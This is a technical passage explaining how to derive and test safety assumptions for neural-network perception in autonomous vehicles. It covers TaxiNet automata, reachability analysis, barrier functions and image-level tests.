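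After a safe estimate the aircraft is at [2][0], where six of the nine estimates are safe. Another left turn takes it to [1][1]. If the network outputs [1][0], the controller goes straight and the aircraft crosses to [0][1], the mirror image of [2][2]. Two right turns take it through [0][0] to [1][2], and going straight from there takes it back to [2][2]. The aircraft can weave across the taxiway forever without violating the assumption, because the safety property doesn't require it to follow the line well.

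The table has seven true classes and nine estimates, which makes 63 pairs. The assumption permits 39 of them, including all seven that a rule requiring the correct class would permit. Correct estimates are therefore also safe once the aircraft has strayed from the centre, which the check with perfect perception did not establish.

Every row also contains at least three safe estimates. The algorithm does not guarantee this, because its backward propagation stops at estimates. For example, in the five-position lane with a soft verge, the fixed-point procedure removed position 2 because no estimate was safe there. The automaton algorithm would still accept a 0 at position 1, then forbid every estimate once the car had drifted to position 2. A network that must report something would violate the assumption there, so the definition of "weakest" still holds, but a runtime monitor based on this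 automaton would raise the alarm one step too late. Giannakopoulou and colleagues say that if an assumption leaves a component with nothing useful to do, this is a sign that something is wrong with the component.

### Why the result is the weakest

Let M₁ be the controller and the aircraft, M₂ any perception component, P the safety property and A the computed assumption over true classes and estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that M₂ satisfies A if and only if M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P, using contradiction for both directions.

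Suppose that M₂ satisfies A but the complete system can fail. Then some run ends in failure, and the true classes and estimates in that run form a sequence that M₁ can follow to the error. The algorithm has therefore marked this sequence, or an initial part of it, as an error. M₂ can produce the same sequence because the run includes its behavior, so M₂ violates A, which contradicts the supposition.

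Now suppose that the complete system is safe but M₂ violates A. Then M₂ can produce a sequence that the algorithm has marked as an error. If M₁ can fail on exactly this sequence, running the two together produces a failure. Otherwise the algorithm marked the sequence during backward propagation, and M₁ fails after one more update of the true class. The sequence then ends with an estimate. Since true classes and estimates alternate, M₂ must read the update next, and the failure follows. Either way the system is unsafe, which is again a contradiction.

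The argument about the additional update is new compared with the 2002 work, and it relies on perception accepting every update. A component that could freeze the aircraft by rejecting updates would keep the system safe while violating A.

As in the fixed-point argument, only the states that the loop visits matter. A network that always reports [1][0] correctly keeps the model aircraft in that state, so it satisfies the assumption even if it is wrong in every other state. If wind could push the aircraft into other states, the model has to include the wind.

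### How the assumption grows

To see how the method scales, Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the distance more finely and kept the three heading classes. They used a MacBook Air to compute assumptions that refer only to the estimates.

| Distance classes | States of controller and aircraft | States of the assumption | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 261 | 13 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 495 | 19 | 0.10 |
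| 15 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 |
| 31 | 8,919 | 91 | 0.40 |
| 51 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.92 |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.53 |

They observe that the assumption seems to grow linearly with the number of possible estimates, and the structure of the model explains why. With n distance classes there are 3n combinations of distance and heading, but the aircraft can never reach two of them. It points right only after moving right, so it cannot point right in the leftmost class, and likewise it cannot point left in the rightmost class. That leaves 3n − 2 true classes, which matches the sizes in the table, 7 for three distance classes and 301 for 101.

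One state per true class is enough because the model has no disturbance. The estimates determine the commands, which determine where the aircraft goes from its known starting point. The assumption can therefore track the true class from the estimates alone.

The model of the controller and the aircraft is larger because it also stores the latest estimate. With three distance classes, each of the seven true classes occurs in 14 situations: one before the controller and the aircraft synchronise, one while the controller waits for an estimate, one after each of the nine estimates and one after each of the three commands. Adding the initial state gives 7 × 14 + 1 = 99 states. The number of true classes and the number of estimates both grow with n, so the model grows with n².

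The last increase, from 51 to 101 distance classes, makes the model about four times as large, but the computation takes 28 times as long. Still, 101 distance classes and three headings give 303 possible network outputs, and Păsăreanu and colleagues consider the method promising for classifiers with hundreds of outputs.

Disturbances could end the linear growth. If a gust may or may not move the aircraft, the estimates no longer determine the true class, and the algorithm has to track sets of possible classes. Seven classes have 127 non-empty subsets, and 301 classes have about 4 × 10⁹⁰. Giannakopoulou and colleagues call determinisation the bottleneck of their algorithm because it is exponential in the worst case. They saw no such growth in the rover software. One component and its property had 426 states, which fell to 18 after the tool merged equivalent ones and to 10 after error propagation.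 Almost no non-determinism remained by then, and the final assumption had 12 states. Making the true class visible also helps, because every update then narrows the set of possible classes again.

### The model and the real aircraft

The theorem is about the discrete model, which describes an aircraft only roughly. According to the table, an aircraft at [2][0] can go straight forever, but this class includes an aircraft 7.5 metres to the right of the centre line that points 11 degrees further right. If "go straight" means holding that heading, this aircraft leaves the taxiway in less than 3 metres. Even an aircraft that starts on the centre line with a heading error of 10 degrees, which counts as class [1][0], crosses the 8-metre limit after 46 metres. The assumption permits the estimates that lead to both accidents.

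The sink makes such mismatches harder to notice. As the second aircraft goes straight and drifts away from the line, its true class changes from [1][0] to [2][0]. The model contains no such move, so the automaton for the assumption over true classes and estimates enters the sink, where it permits everything. A program that followed this automaton would stop checking when the aircraft did something unexpected. Engineers who can observe the true class would do better to treat an update the model rules out as an alarm.

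Dividing distance into 101 classes instead of three does not make the model a better description of the aircraft. In each version, a turn moves the aircraft by one distance class, which is more than 5 metres with three classes and 16 centimetres with 101. The heading changes by a full class, about 23 degrees, in both. The scaling experiment measures how the computation performs with more outputs.

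In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, the same group uses five distance classes with boundaries at 1.6, 4.8 and 8 metres on either side. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses the same five-by-three grid. A turn in the five-class model moves the aircraft by roughly 3 metres. Neither grid establishes which distance is right for a given speed and time between pictures.

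A proof about the real aircraft would need a conservative model, one that includes, for each class and command, every class the aircraft could reach from any point in the starting class. On the three-by-three grid, this would probably make the assumption empty. An aircraft in an outer class might be centimetres from the edge and pointing outwards, where no command is certain to keep it from crossing, and an aircraft in the middle class might be about to enter an outer one. Smaller classes would reduce the precision lost at each boundary, but a conservative model is non-deterministic, which makes determinisation computationally intensive.

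Adding variables enlarges the model even faster than refining the grid. If the heading also had 101 classes, the network would have 10,201 possible outputs, and the model would need about 104 million states to pair each true class with each estimate. Adding speed or a second sensor would multiply this number again.

Păsăreanu and colleagues leave continuous motion to future work, but they expect the assumption method to extend to hybrid automata, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches. They also plan to refine their models and validate them through hardware simulations. For an aircraft with both a camera and a laser scanner, they would still have to split the assumption into separate assumptions for each perception component.

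### Learning, smaller alphabets and grouped estimates

Păsăreanu and colleagues name several ways of handling larger models, including learning the assumption gradually instead of constructing it all at once. Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003), in *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification*, do this with L*, an algorithm that infers an unknown automaton from two kinds of information. A model checker determines whether M₁ stays safe under individual sequences of actions. It also checks the two premises of the assume-guarantee rule, in order, for each complete candidate assumption. If M₁ can fail under the candidate, the candidate is too weak, and the failing run shows what to exclude. If M₁ is safe but M₂ violates the candidate, the violating run is either a real failure of the system or a harmless behaviour that the next candidate should permit.

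Each candidate has more states than the last, so if the weakest assumption has n states, L* produces at most n − 1 wrong candidates. It often stops much earlier, because a stricter assumption that M₂ satisfies is enough to prove the system safe.

Early stopping requires a model of M₂, however, and none exists for a camera and a neural network. Engineers could still run L* on M₁ alone until it reaches the weakest assumption. The number of sequences to check then grows with kn², where k is the number of visible actions and n is the number of states. With 303 estimates and 301 states, that is roughly 27 million sequences, whereas the direct construction took 82 seconds. Learning would help mainly when M₁ is too large to construct in full, since each check only needs to simulate one sequence.

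Shrinking the interface alphabet, the set of actions that an assumption may mention, can also make verification more efficient. The technique goes back to *Refining Interface Alphabets for Compositional Verification* (2007). In *Learning to divide and conquer*, Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008) start with a few of the actions that two components share and add others only when a counterexample shows that they matter. In an earlier case study, they had chosen a small alphabet by hand, which made verification orders of magnitude more efficient than checking the whole system at once. For perception, a smaller alphabet makes the assumption stricter. The refinement also uses counterexamples from both components, so the lack of a model for the camera is a problem here too.

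Grouping estimates suits TaxiNet best. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest merging the estimates that the controller uses in the same way. The controller turns left after [1][2], [2][0] and [2][2], so a single estimate, "turn left", can replace all three in the model. The estimates for each of the other two commands can be merged too. The assumption loses nothing, because estimates that trigger the same command have the same effect on the aircraft.

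With three possible estimates instead of 303, each true class occurs in 8 situations instead of 308, and the model with 101 distance classes shrinks from 92,709 states to 2,409. The number of states now grows linearly with the number of distance classes. After the computation, engineers can expand each group into its original estimates to obtain the full assumption.

Grouping works this well only because the controller has few commands. In the lane-keeping car, almost every change in the estimated distance or angle changes the steering angle, so few estimates can be grouped until the steering reaches its limit.

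## Continuous systems: invariants, optimisation and reachability

A model checker can compute the weakest assumption for TaxiNet because the model has a short list of positions, headings and estimates. In the lane-keeping car all of these are real numbers, and a coarse grid of classes describes the car's motion badly. Control engineers therefore work with the equations themselves. Some choose an invariant and calculate which errors keep the plant inside it, while others calculate how far the worst errors could push the plant within a given time. (From here on, e stands for the perception error, z − m(x), and no longer for the surroundings.)

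### Error bounds for a cart

Take the cart that moves back by half its estimated offset, and double every length. The track now runs from −2 to 2 metres, and the disturbance w pushes the cart by up to 0.2 metres. The estimate is x + e, so the next offset is

x′ = x − 0.5(x + e) + w = 0.5x − 0.5e + w.

Suppose an engineer wants a single bound ε on the size of the error that holds everywhere on the track. The worst case occurs when the cart is at the edge, the network underestimates the offset, and the disturbance pushes outwards. The next offset is then 1 + 0.5ε + 0.2, which stays within 2 metres only if ε is at most 1.6.

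As on the shorter track, a bound that depends on the position is much looser. The cart stays on the track for every disturbance exactly when x − e lies between −3.6 and 3.6, which gives these intervals:

| Position x | Permitted errors e |
|---|---|
| −2 | −5.6 to 1.6 |
| 0 | −3.6 to 3.6 |
| 1 | −2.6 to 4.6 |
| 2 | −1.6 to 5.6 |

Each interval is 7.2 metres wide, but only errors from −1.6 to 1.6 metres lie in all of them. At the right-hand edge, the network could report an offset of 7.6 metres, far beyond the end of the track. The controller would move the cart 3.8 metres to the left, and even a push in the same direction would take it no further than the opposite edge.

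The uniform bound also loosens if the cart starts in the middle and only has to stay safe for a few steps. In the first step, it can move at most q = 0.5ε + 0.2 from the middle. After each further step, its maximum offset is half the previous maximum plus q.

| Steps | Largest offset | Largest safe ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | q | 3.60 |
| 2 | 1.5q | 2.27 |
| 3 | 1.75q | 1.89 |
| 4 | 1.875q | 1.73 |
| no limit | approaches 2q | 1.60 |

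For one step, the bound equals the tolerance at x = 0, because the cart acts only on an estimate made there. Over an unlimited run, starting there gives no advantage, because the cart can eventually leave the track under any bound above 1.6.

For linear plants with more variables, the same sum of ever smaller contributions gives the set of states that disturbances can reach. Mulagaleti, Bemporad and Zanon (2023), in *Computation of safe disturbance sets using implicit RPI sets*, run this calculation backwards to look for a set of disturbances whose reachable outputs fill as much of the allowed region as possible without leaving it. The sum has infinitely many terms and usually no exact finite description, so they enclose it in a slightly larger set whose approximation error the user sets beforehand. Some earlier methods only found the largest factor by which a given disturbance set could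 grow, while others found the largest disturbance set for an invariant chosen in advance.

With a linear controller, a perception error is a disturbance of this kind, because it adds the term −0.5e to the cart's equation. The method uses one disturbance set for all states, so on the cart it could find the bound of 1.6 but not the wider intervals in the table.

### A safe radius for each cell

The lane-keeping car's equations contain sines and arctangents, so nobody can read the permitted errors off them as for the cart. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, hand the calculation to an optimiser. Their simulated car drives at 2.8 metres per second in a lane 4 metres wide and updates its steering every tenth of a second. They proceed in three steps:

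1. They divide the car's states, with offsets up to 1.2 metres and headings up to 15 degrees, into 40, 80 or 160 rectangular cells.
2. In each cell they run LaneNet on labelled images from the simulator and fit a formula A·m(x) + b to its outputs by linear regression. This formula gives the centre of the permitted set.
3. They search for the estimate closest to the centre that would break the invariant from some state in the cell. The distance to it is the safe radius.

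Step 3 is an optimisation problem over the state x and the estimate z, where R is the invariant:

minimise ‖z − (A·m(x) + b)‖ subject to x in the cell and f(x, g(z)) not in R.

One cell of the 80-cell grid covers offsets from 0.9 to 1.2 metres and headings from 12 to 15 degrees. The solver, Gurobi, returns a distance and a bound on how far it may exceed the true minimum. Hsieh and colleagues subtract this bound, so numerical inaccuracy can only make the radius too small. If no estimate can break the invariant, the problem has no solution and they set the radius to infinity.

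They then insert the permitted sets into the C code of the controller and vehicle model and check the combination with CBMC, a model checker for C programs. This guards against differences between the formulas and the code. (The code calculates the arctangent with a different function, for example, to avoid dividing by zero.)

| Images used | 40 cells | 80 cells | 160 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads with two, four and six lanes | 271 s | 617 s | 1,097 s |
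| Two-lane road only | 364 s | 765 s | 1,351 s |

The average time per cell is between 7 and 10 seconds in every case, so the total time depends mainly on the number of cells, which grows exponentially with the number of quantities that perception estimates. Hsieh and colleagues also tried dividing the states into four quadrants and eight bands of increasing tracking error, because the number of bands need not grow with the number of quantities.

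The resulting set is the largest safe ball around a centre computed from the data, and it is usually smaller than the weakest assumption. In the cart example, for the cell from x = 1 to x = 2, a network with no bias has a radius of 1.6, because the nearest dangerous errors lie just below −1.6, at x = 2. If the network overstates the offset by 1.5 metres on average, the nearest dangerous errors lie just below −1.6 at x = 2 and just above 4.6 at x = 1, both 3.1 metres from the centre. The biased network's radius is almost twice as large because its bias moves the centre away from the dangerous errors below −1.6.

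Neither ball contains all the safe errors at x = 2, which run up to 5.6. The permitted estimates run from 2x − 3.6 to 2x + 3.6, so the construction would return all of them only for a network that outputs twice the true offset.

For the car, the shape of the ball also causes a loss, because a ball excludes many harmless combinations of errors in distance and angle. Smaller cells reduce the loss from using one radius for a whole cell, since the worst state in a cell no longer limits states far away from it, but they don't reduce the loss from the shape.

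A network that leaves its ball may therefore still be safe. If the fitted centre is a dangerous estimate, the permitted set is empty, even though a different network might have a large permitted set in the same cell.

### How the invariant decides the tolerance

Hsieh and colleagues first required that the car's tracking error, the length of the vector (d, ψ), never grow from one step to the next. This is a standard way to prove that a controller brings a vehicle back to its path, but it leaves almost no tolerance for perception error in the middle of the lane, where the car is safest.

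For example, if there is no disturbance and the only requirement is that the cart's offset must not grow, the error for a cart at distance x to the right of the middle must lie between −x and 3x. At 2 metres, the network may understate the offset by up to 2 metres or overstate it by up to 6. At 10 centimetres, the limits are 10 and 30 centimetres, and in the exact middle the network must make no error. With the disturbance included, even a perfect network fails the requirement within 40 centimetres of the middle, because a push can leave the cart further out than it was.

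The same thing happens to a car that is centred and aligned with its lane. Its tracking error is zero, and it stays zero only if the steering angle is exactly zero. Some wrong estimates also produce that steering angle, because their errors in distance and angle cancel. They form a curve through the correct estimate, and the largest ball that fits inside a curve has radius zero.

The region without tolerance moves when the definition of tracking error changes. If the error is only the distance from the centre line, a band along the centre line has almost no tolerance. If the error is the combined term ψ + arctan(K·d/v), the band runs through the states where heading ψ and offset d cancel. The combined-error pattern also appears for a robot that drives between rows of maize, which has a different vehicle model and network. The lane and the car's physics are the same under every definition,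 so the missing tolerance comes from the proof method.

Hsieh and colleagues then relaxed the requirement to a barrier, which lets the tracking error grow but never above 1.27. This keeps the car within 1.27 metres of the centre line, inside the lane edge at 2 metres. With their constants, the hardest possible steering moves a centred car sideways by 16 centimetres and turns it by 5 degrees in one step, which raises the tracking error from 0 to about 0.18. No estimate can therefore push a centred car past the barrier in one step, so the radius of the permitted set there, which was zero under the earlier requirement, becomes infinite. By the same calculation, the radius is infinite in every cell up to 0.9 metres from the centre line. Only the outer cells still constrain the network, and LaneNet fits the permitted sets badly only where the car is far from the centre line and pointing further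 outwards.

At the centre of the lane, the barrier allows headings of up to 73 degrees, but the grid cells only cover headings up to 15. A wrong estimate could therefore turn the car beyond the grid's range without violating the barrier, so a complete proof also needs permitted sets for those larger headings. The barrier also no longer shows that the car returns to the centre.

Astorga and colleagues found a compromise for the same car, requiring it to move towards the centre line only when it is far enough away. On the cart without disturbances, one could require the next offset to be at most 0.5 metres or the present offset, whichever is greater. The network may then be wrong by up to 1 metre in the middle, and the cart still cannot drift further out when its offset is more than 0.5 metres.

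### Perception error as an opponent

Instead of choosing an invariant, an engineer can calculate which states are doomed. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from the theory of differential games, finds all states from which an opponent can force the plant into failure within a time T. Suppose the opponent controls the cart's disturbance and can also choose any perception error up to 1.8 metres. With no steps left, the cart is safe anywhere between −2 and 2. With one step left it must be within 1.8 metres of the middle, with two steps within 1.4 and with three within 0.6. With four steps left no position is safe. (This agrees with the earlier table, where 1.8 lies between the bounds for three and four steps.)

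In continuous time, a value function V(x, t) replaces these intervals. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest failure, negative if the plant has already failed. V(x, t) is the smallest l that the opponent can bring about between time t and the end. The states with V ≤ 0 form the backward reachable tube, and the plant is safe from every state outside it. The function satisfies

min{∂V/∂t + H, l − V} = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x),

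so a program can start from the final time and work backwards. H is the rate at which V changes as the plant moves when both sides make their best choices. The term l − V ensures that a run which fails briefly and then recovers still counts as a failure.

In the textbook version, the controller chooses the command that is best for safety and always knows the true state. A controller that acts on camera estimates does not know it. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, avoid this problem by keeping the controller fixed. The opponent then makes the only remaining choices, the disturbance and the error:

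H = min over w and e of ∇V · f(x, g(x + e), w).

Perception is treated as an adversary here, whereas in the safety game that defines the weakest assumption it acts to keep the system safe. The engineer supplies the set of possible errors, and the program checks whether the system stays safe under the worst of them.

The textbook version is closer to the weakest assumption. If every command has some estimate that triggers it, choosing the best estimate amounts to choosing the best command, and the states outside the textbook tube are the set W from the fixed-point procedure. Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, point out that a system outside the tube may apply any command until it reaches the boundary, where it must apply the safe one. The weakest assumption in continuous time would therefore allow any estimate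 inside W and require one that triggers the safe command only at the boundary. Because a camera delivers images at intervals, this requirement must instead cover a zone at least as wide as the distance the plant can travel between two images.

### A taxiing aircraft and a lunar rover

Lin and colleagues tested their method on an aircraft that taxies at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the centre line. A network estimates the offset p and the heading θ from a wing camera, and the controller turns the aircraft at a rate of tan(−0.013p − 0.44θ). The researchers measured the network's errors on simulated runway images and chose bounds on the errors in p and θ that cover a given share of the measurements. With bounds that cover up to 99.68 per cent of the measurements, the aircraft provably stays on the runway for 20 seconds from its starting position. Each calculation used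 a grid of about a million points and took at most 2 seconds on a graphics processor.

The proof allows for the worst error within the bounds at every instant for 20 seconds, and a real network is unlikely to perform that badly. But the proof does not cover the roughly one error in 300 that falls outside the bounds.

The original controller fails at 99.7 per cent coverage, and Lin and colleagues used the method to find better gains. If the controller responds too strongly to the estimated offset, it overcorrects and steers the aircraft off the runway. If it responds too strongly to the heading, the aircraft can drift sideways while the estimates show it as aligned.

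The cart has a similar optimum. When it moves back by half the estimated offset, the uniform tolerance is 1.6 metres. Moving back by only a quarter lowers this to 1.2 metres, because the cart returns too weakly. Moving back by the whole estimate raises it to 1.8 metres, but lowers the tolerance in the middle of the track from 3.6 to 1.8 metres. Any stronger correction reduces the uniform tolerance.

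The second case study is a lunar rover that navigates by camera at night. Its position error grows by up to 10 centimetres per second in each direction while its headlights are off. Switching them on resets the error to zero but uses energy. Lin and colleagues compared a planning algorithm with a neural network trained to imitate it. They could not solve the minimisation in H exactly for the neural controller, so they used a network verifier to compute a set containing every command the controller might give under the permitted errors, and let the opponent choose any command in that set. This can only enlarge the unsafe set, so the guarantee remains valid.

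They also simulated 10,000 runs from each grid state under the planning algorithm, with random errors. The simulations missed many states that the reachability calculation identified as unsafe. The calculation also produced concrete error sequences that led to collisions.

For each state, they then calculated how long the rover could drive in the dark before the growing error brought it to a point where even perfect perception could not save it. This comes close to a top-down assumption, because the plant and controller determine how much error is tolerable from each state, and the rover uses the calculated time to decide when to switch on its lights.

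The choice of algorithm affects how much tolerance remains. In a simpler rover problem, Lin and colleagues compared their method with NNV, a tool that propagates sets of states through the equations and encloses them in simple shapes at each step. NNV's unsafe set was 1.9 times as large as theirs for a horizon of 0.5 seconds and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds, because the excess from each enclosure carries into the next. A perception assumption derived from the larger set would be valid but stricter than necessary.

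### Estimates that come with their own uncertainty

A fixed error bound ignores useful information if the perception system can estimate its current reliability. Many robots combine successive measurements in a Kalman filter, which maintains an estimate of the state and a covariance matrix that describes the estimate's uncertainty. Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, include both in the state of the reachability problem. For a planar drone, this increases the number of variables from six to nine, which is too many for a grid, so they train a neural network to approximate the value function.

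The opponent chooses the innovation, the difference between a new measurement and the one the filter expected, up to κ standard deviations. The method also enlarges the obstacle by κ times the standard deviation of the position in its most uncertain direction. For a position in the plane, if V is positive at some moment, the robot is outside the real obstacle at that moment with a probability of at least 86.5 per cent when κ = 2 and 98.9 per cent when κ = 3.

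In the simulations, a safety filter overrides the normal controller when V gets close to zero. Paudel and Borquez compared their filter with one that treats the estimate as exact and one that adds a constant safety margin based on the highest uncertainty they considered. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision, with κ = 3.

| System | Estimate treated as exact | Large constant margin | Changing uncertainty included |
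|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle evading a pursuer (7,500 runs) | 26.9% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Drone passing an obstacle in wind (2,000 runs) | 70.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Car whose position signal weakens with distance (2,000 runs) | 61.3% | 0% | 0% |

For the drone and the car, a large enough constant margin also prevents collisions, but it interferes more. It overrides the car's controller in 49 per cent of time steps, compared with 29 per cent when the filter adjusts to the actual uncertainty. For the evading vehicle, the unsafe region is on average 14 to 37 times as large as with perfect knowledge, depending on the initial uncertainty, and the filter intervenes in almost every run. Paudel and Borquez deliberately chose large sensor noise, and less noise would shrink the region.

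The collision figures may make the guarantee look stronger than it is. It applies to each moment separately, so a 1.1 per cent risk at every moment could add up over a long run. It also requires the errors to be normally distributed with the covariance that the filter reports. A network that misreads the same road marking in successive images would violate this, and the reported uncertainty could shrink while the actual error stayed the same. The trained value function is also approximate. Where Paudel and Borquez could compare it with a grid solution, it classed 4 to 9 per cent of the unsafe region as safe.

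### Searching for the largest safe error

Both reachability methods start from an error model and determine whether the plant is safe. To derive the error model instead, an engineer has to run them repeatedly. This is easy with a single bound ε, because a larger bound allows every error that a smaller one does. A plant that is unsafe at one value of ε is therefore unsafe at every larger value, so a single threshold separates the safe values from the unsafe ones.

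An engineer can find the threshold between safe and unsafe values by bisection. The engineer tests the midpoint between a safe value and an unsafe one, replaces whichever gave the same result as the midpoint, and repeats. Ten rounds narrow the interval by a factor of about 1,000, which takes 20 seconds at 2 seconds per calculation, as for the taxiing aircraft. The coverage of 99.68 per cent is such a threshold, since coverage combines the bounds on offset and heading into one number.

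The argument works for bounds on the error but not for every parameter of a perception system. In the Kalman filter, noisier measurements make the estimate less certain, but they also make the filter react less to each measurement, which reduces the opponent's influence. So a search over the noise level would have to check for several thresholds.

With separate bounds there is no single largest answer. If the taxiing aircraft's errors stay constant, it settles where the turning command is zero. From the published gains, one degree of heading error then shifts it sideways by 0.59 metres, as much as an offset error of 0.59 metres. To stay within 10 metres, it can tolerate an offset error of 2 metres together with a heading error of about 13 degrees, or 6 metres together with about 7 degrees. Each pair lies on the boundary between safe and unsafe, and nothing in the plant makes one better than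 the other. (Errors that vary over time could push the aircraft slightly further.)

*Computing the Complete Pareto Front* (2015) treats the general form of this problem. A yes-or-no function of several whole numbers is monotone if raising any of them can never turn a yes into a no. The Pareto front consists of the yes points at which lowering any number would give a no. If each number is a required level of accuracy for perception, the front contains all the least demanding combinations that keep the plant safe. With two error bounds and 100 levels for each, a program can trace the front step by step with about 200 safety calculations instead of 10,000. With three bounds, the front is a surface that may contain thousands of points.

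Borquez and colleagues avoid repeating the calculation for each value of a parameter, such as the strength of the disturbance. They treat the parameter as an additional state that never changes, and train one neural network to give the value function for all its values. In their two-vehicle example, the parameter is how sharply the evading vehicle can turn, and training took 75 minutes, hardly longer than for a fixed value. If the parameter were the error bound, an engineer could look up, for any starting state, the largest bound at which V is still positive. Because the network is approximate, a more exact method should then confirm the chosen bound.

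Even an exact search does not find the weakest assumption, because it applies the same error bound at every point of the run. It finds the largest such bound, of a given shape, that the plant can tolerate from a given start. For the cart on a run of unlimited length, that bound is 1.6 metres, although an error of 3.6 metres is harmless whenever the cart is in the middle.

### Barrier functions that adapt the command

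All the calculations so far leave the controller unchanged. With control barrier functions, the controller can adjust its commands to compensate for uncertain perception. A barrier function B(x) is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The controller must ensure that B never falls faster than a rate α(B), which shrinks to zero at the edge, so the plant can approach the edge only more and more slowly.

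Suppose a motor sets the cart's velocity u directly and there is no disturbance. The rule for the right-hand edge could be that u must not exceed 2 − x, the remaining distance. If the estimate z may be wrong by up to ε, the controller can use u ≤ 2 − z − ε, which is safe for every position the cart might be in. The left-hand edge requires u ≥ −2 − z + ε. If ε is more than 2 metres, no velocity satisfies both rules, even though a cart that stood still would stay on the track.

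Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, generalise this reasoning. They assume that B changes at a rate p(x) + q(x)·u, where p comes from the plant's own motion and q describes the effect of the command. The controller can evaluate p and q only at the estimate. But if Lp, Lq and Lα limit how fast p, q and α(B) can vary from state to state, it can subtract the largest possible mistake:

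p(z) + q(z)·u − ε(Lp + Lα + Lq‖u‖) ≥ −α(B(z)).

At each moment, the controller picks a command that satisfies this inequality and is as close as possible to the one it would normally give. Strong commands carry a penalty because their effect is uncertain too.

The inequality also works in the top-down direction. Dean and colleagues ask how large ε may be if some command is to satisfy it, and find that an error is tolerable at state x if it is smaller than

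max{ ‖q(x)‖ / (2Lq), (p(x) + α(B(x))) / (2(Lp + Lα)) }.

If the error is below the first value, a strong enough command will help despite uncertainty about its effect. If the error is below the second, the plant is moving safely enough without a command. The factor 2 appears because the formula refers to the true state, while the controller works from an estimate that may already be wrong by ε.

Like the weakest assumption, this tolerance depends on the state, and its formula can be evaluated without a search. It is stricter because it limits only the size of the error, so an error towards the edge counts the same as one away from it, and because the constants Lp, Lq and Lα describe the worst variation anywhere in the safe set. The weakest assumption also describes the errors an existing controller can tolerate, while this formula describes the errors for which a cautious controller still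 has a safe command.

Dean and colleagues simulated a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance, and estimated its position and tilt from camera images with a model trained on 800 labelled pictures. An ordinary barrier controller left the safe set even though its estimation error never exceeded 0.183. The robust controller, designed for ε = 0.2, stayed inside even though its error reached 0.201, which is consistent with the design condition being sufficient but not necessary for safety. The simulation is not a strict proof, because Dean and colleagues estimated the constants from a grid of sample states and could have missed steeper variation between those states.

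They also use the tolerance to plan data collection. In their simple model of learning, the error at a state shrinks as the number of training images from nearby states grows. States with a small tolerance therefore need more images, and an engineer can calculate how many before training the network.

The inequality requires a known error bound, and if that bound is large enough, there may be no command that satisfies it. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) adds a robustness term to the barrier condition instead of fixing a bound in advance. The plant stays in the original safe set when errors are small, and in a larger set when they exceed a threshold. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) is an adaptive version for images unlike the training data, where a bound measured beforehand may no longer hold.

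Dean and colleagues also place no limit on the size of u, so their tolerance can depend on a command that no real motor could deliver. Van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026) account for motor limits in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*. They predict where a backup controller would take the plant from the estimated state, and surround the prediction with a tube wide enough to contain the true path. They then tighten the safety condition by the width of the tube.

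## Testing labelled images against the assumption

Once engineers know which estimates are safe in each state, they can test a network without moving a vehicle. They need images labelled with the vehicle's true state at the time of capture. For each image, they run the network and check whether its estimate is one of the safe ones for that state.

### From the automaton to rules for single images

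The assumption for TaxiNet is an automaton that accepts or rejects whole sequences of events, so a direct check needs images in the order in which an aircraft would record them. Păsăreanu and colleagues avoid this requirement with their local specifications for single images. They start from the version of the automaton that still contains the error state. For each state with a transition into the error state, their algorithm does the following:

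1. List the estimates that lead to the error state. All other estimates are safe.
2. Find every true class whose update leads into this state.
3. For each such class, write the rule "if this is the true class, the estimate must be one of the safe ones".

For example, when the true class becomes [2][2], the automaton enters a state in which the network must report [1][2], [2][0] or [2][2]. The automaton yields six rules of this kind. There is no rule for class [1][0] because every estimate is safe there.

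A perception module that satisfies all the rules also satisfies the assumption. If a module violates the assumption, it can produce a sequence that ends in the error state. The last event of that sequence is an estimate, because the algorithm has already propagated errors back over every other kind of event. Just before that estimate, the automaton was in some state q, which it had entered on an update of the true class. The rule for that class excludes every estimate that leads from q to the error state, so the module violates that rule.

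The converse does not hold. A module that always recognises [1][0] satisfies the assumption whatever it reports elsewhere, yet the test still counts its answers at [2][2]. The rules also ignore history. Suppose the car in the five-position lane becomes a fast car after ten steps. At position 0 any estimate is safe early in the run, but later only 0 is. A single image doesn't show how many steps have passed, so a network that obeys the rules must report 0 from the beginning. (In the TaxiNet automaton each true class leads to only one state, so nothing is lost in this way.)

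The rules also don't cover [0][2], because the model aircraft never reaches it, although a real aircraft returning from the left side is in that class. The plant model still defines what each command would do there. Turning further right would break the heading limit, so an engineer can add the missing rule by hand and forbid the three estimates that trigger a right turn.

### Testing one image

To test TaxiNet's actual outputs, Păsăreanu and colleagues translate the classes back into metres and degrees. Take an image labelled 4 metres right of the line and 20 degrees to the right, which is class [2][2]. The network passes in any of these cases:

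- It reports a distance between −2.7 and 2.7 metres and a heading between 11.66 and 35 degrees.
- It reports a distance between 2.7 and 8 metres and a heading between −11.67 and 11.66 degrees.
- It reports a distance between 2.7 and 8 metres and a heading between 11.66 and 35 degrees.

Suppose one network reports 7 metres and 0 degrees. It is wrong by 3 metres and 20 degrees, but it passes because the controller still turns left. A second network reports 2.5 metres and 11 degrees. Both errors are smaller, at 1.5 metres and 9 degrees, but it fails because its output falls into class [1][0] and the controller goes straight on towards the edge.

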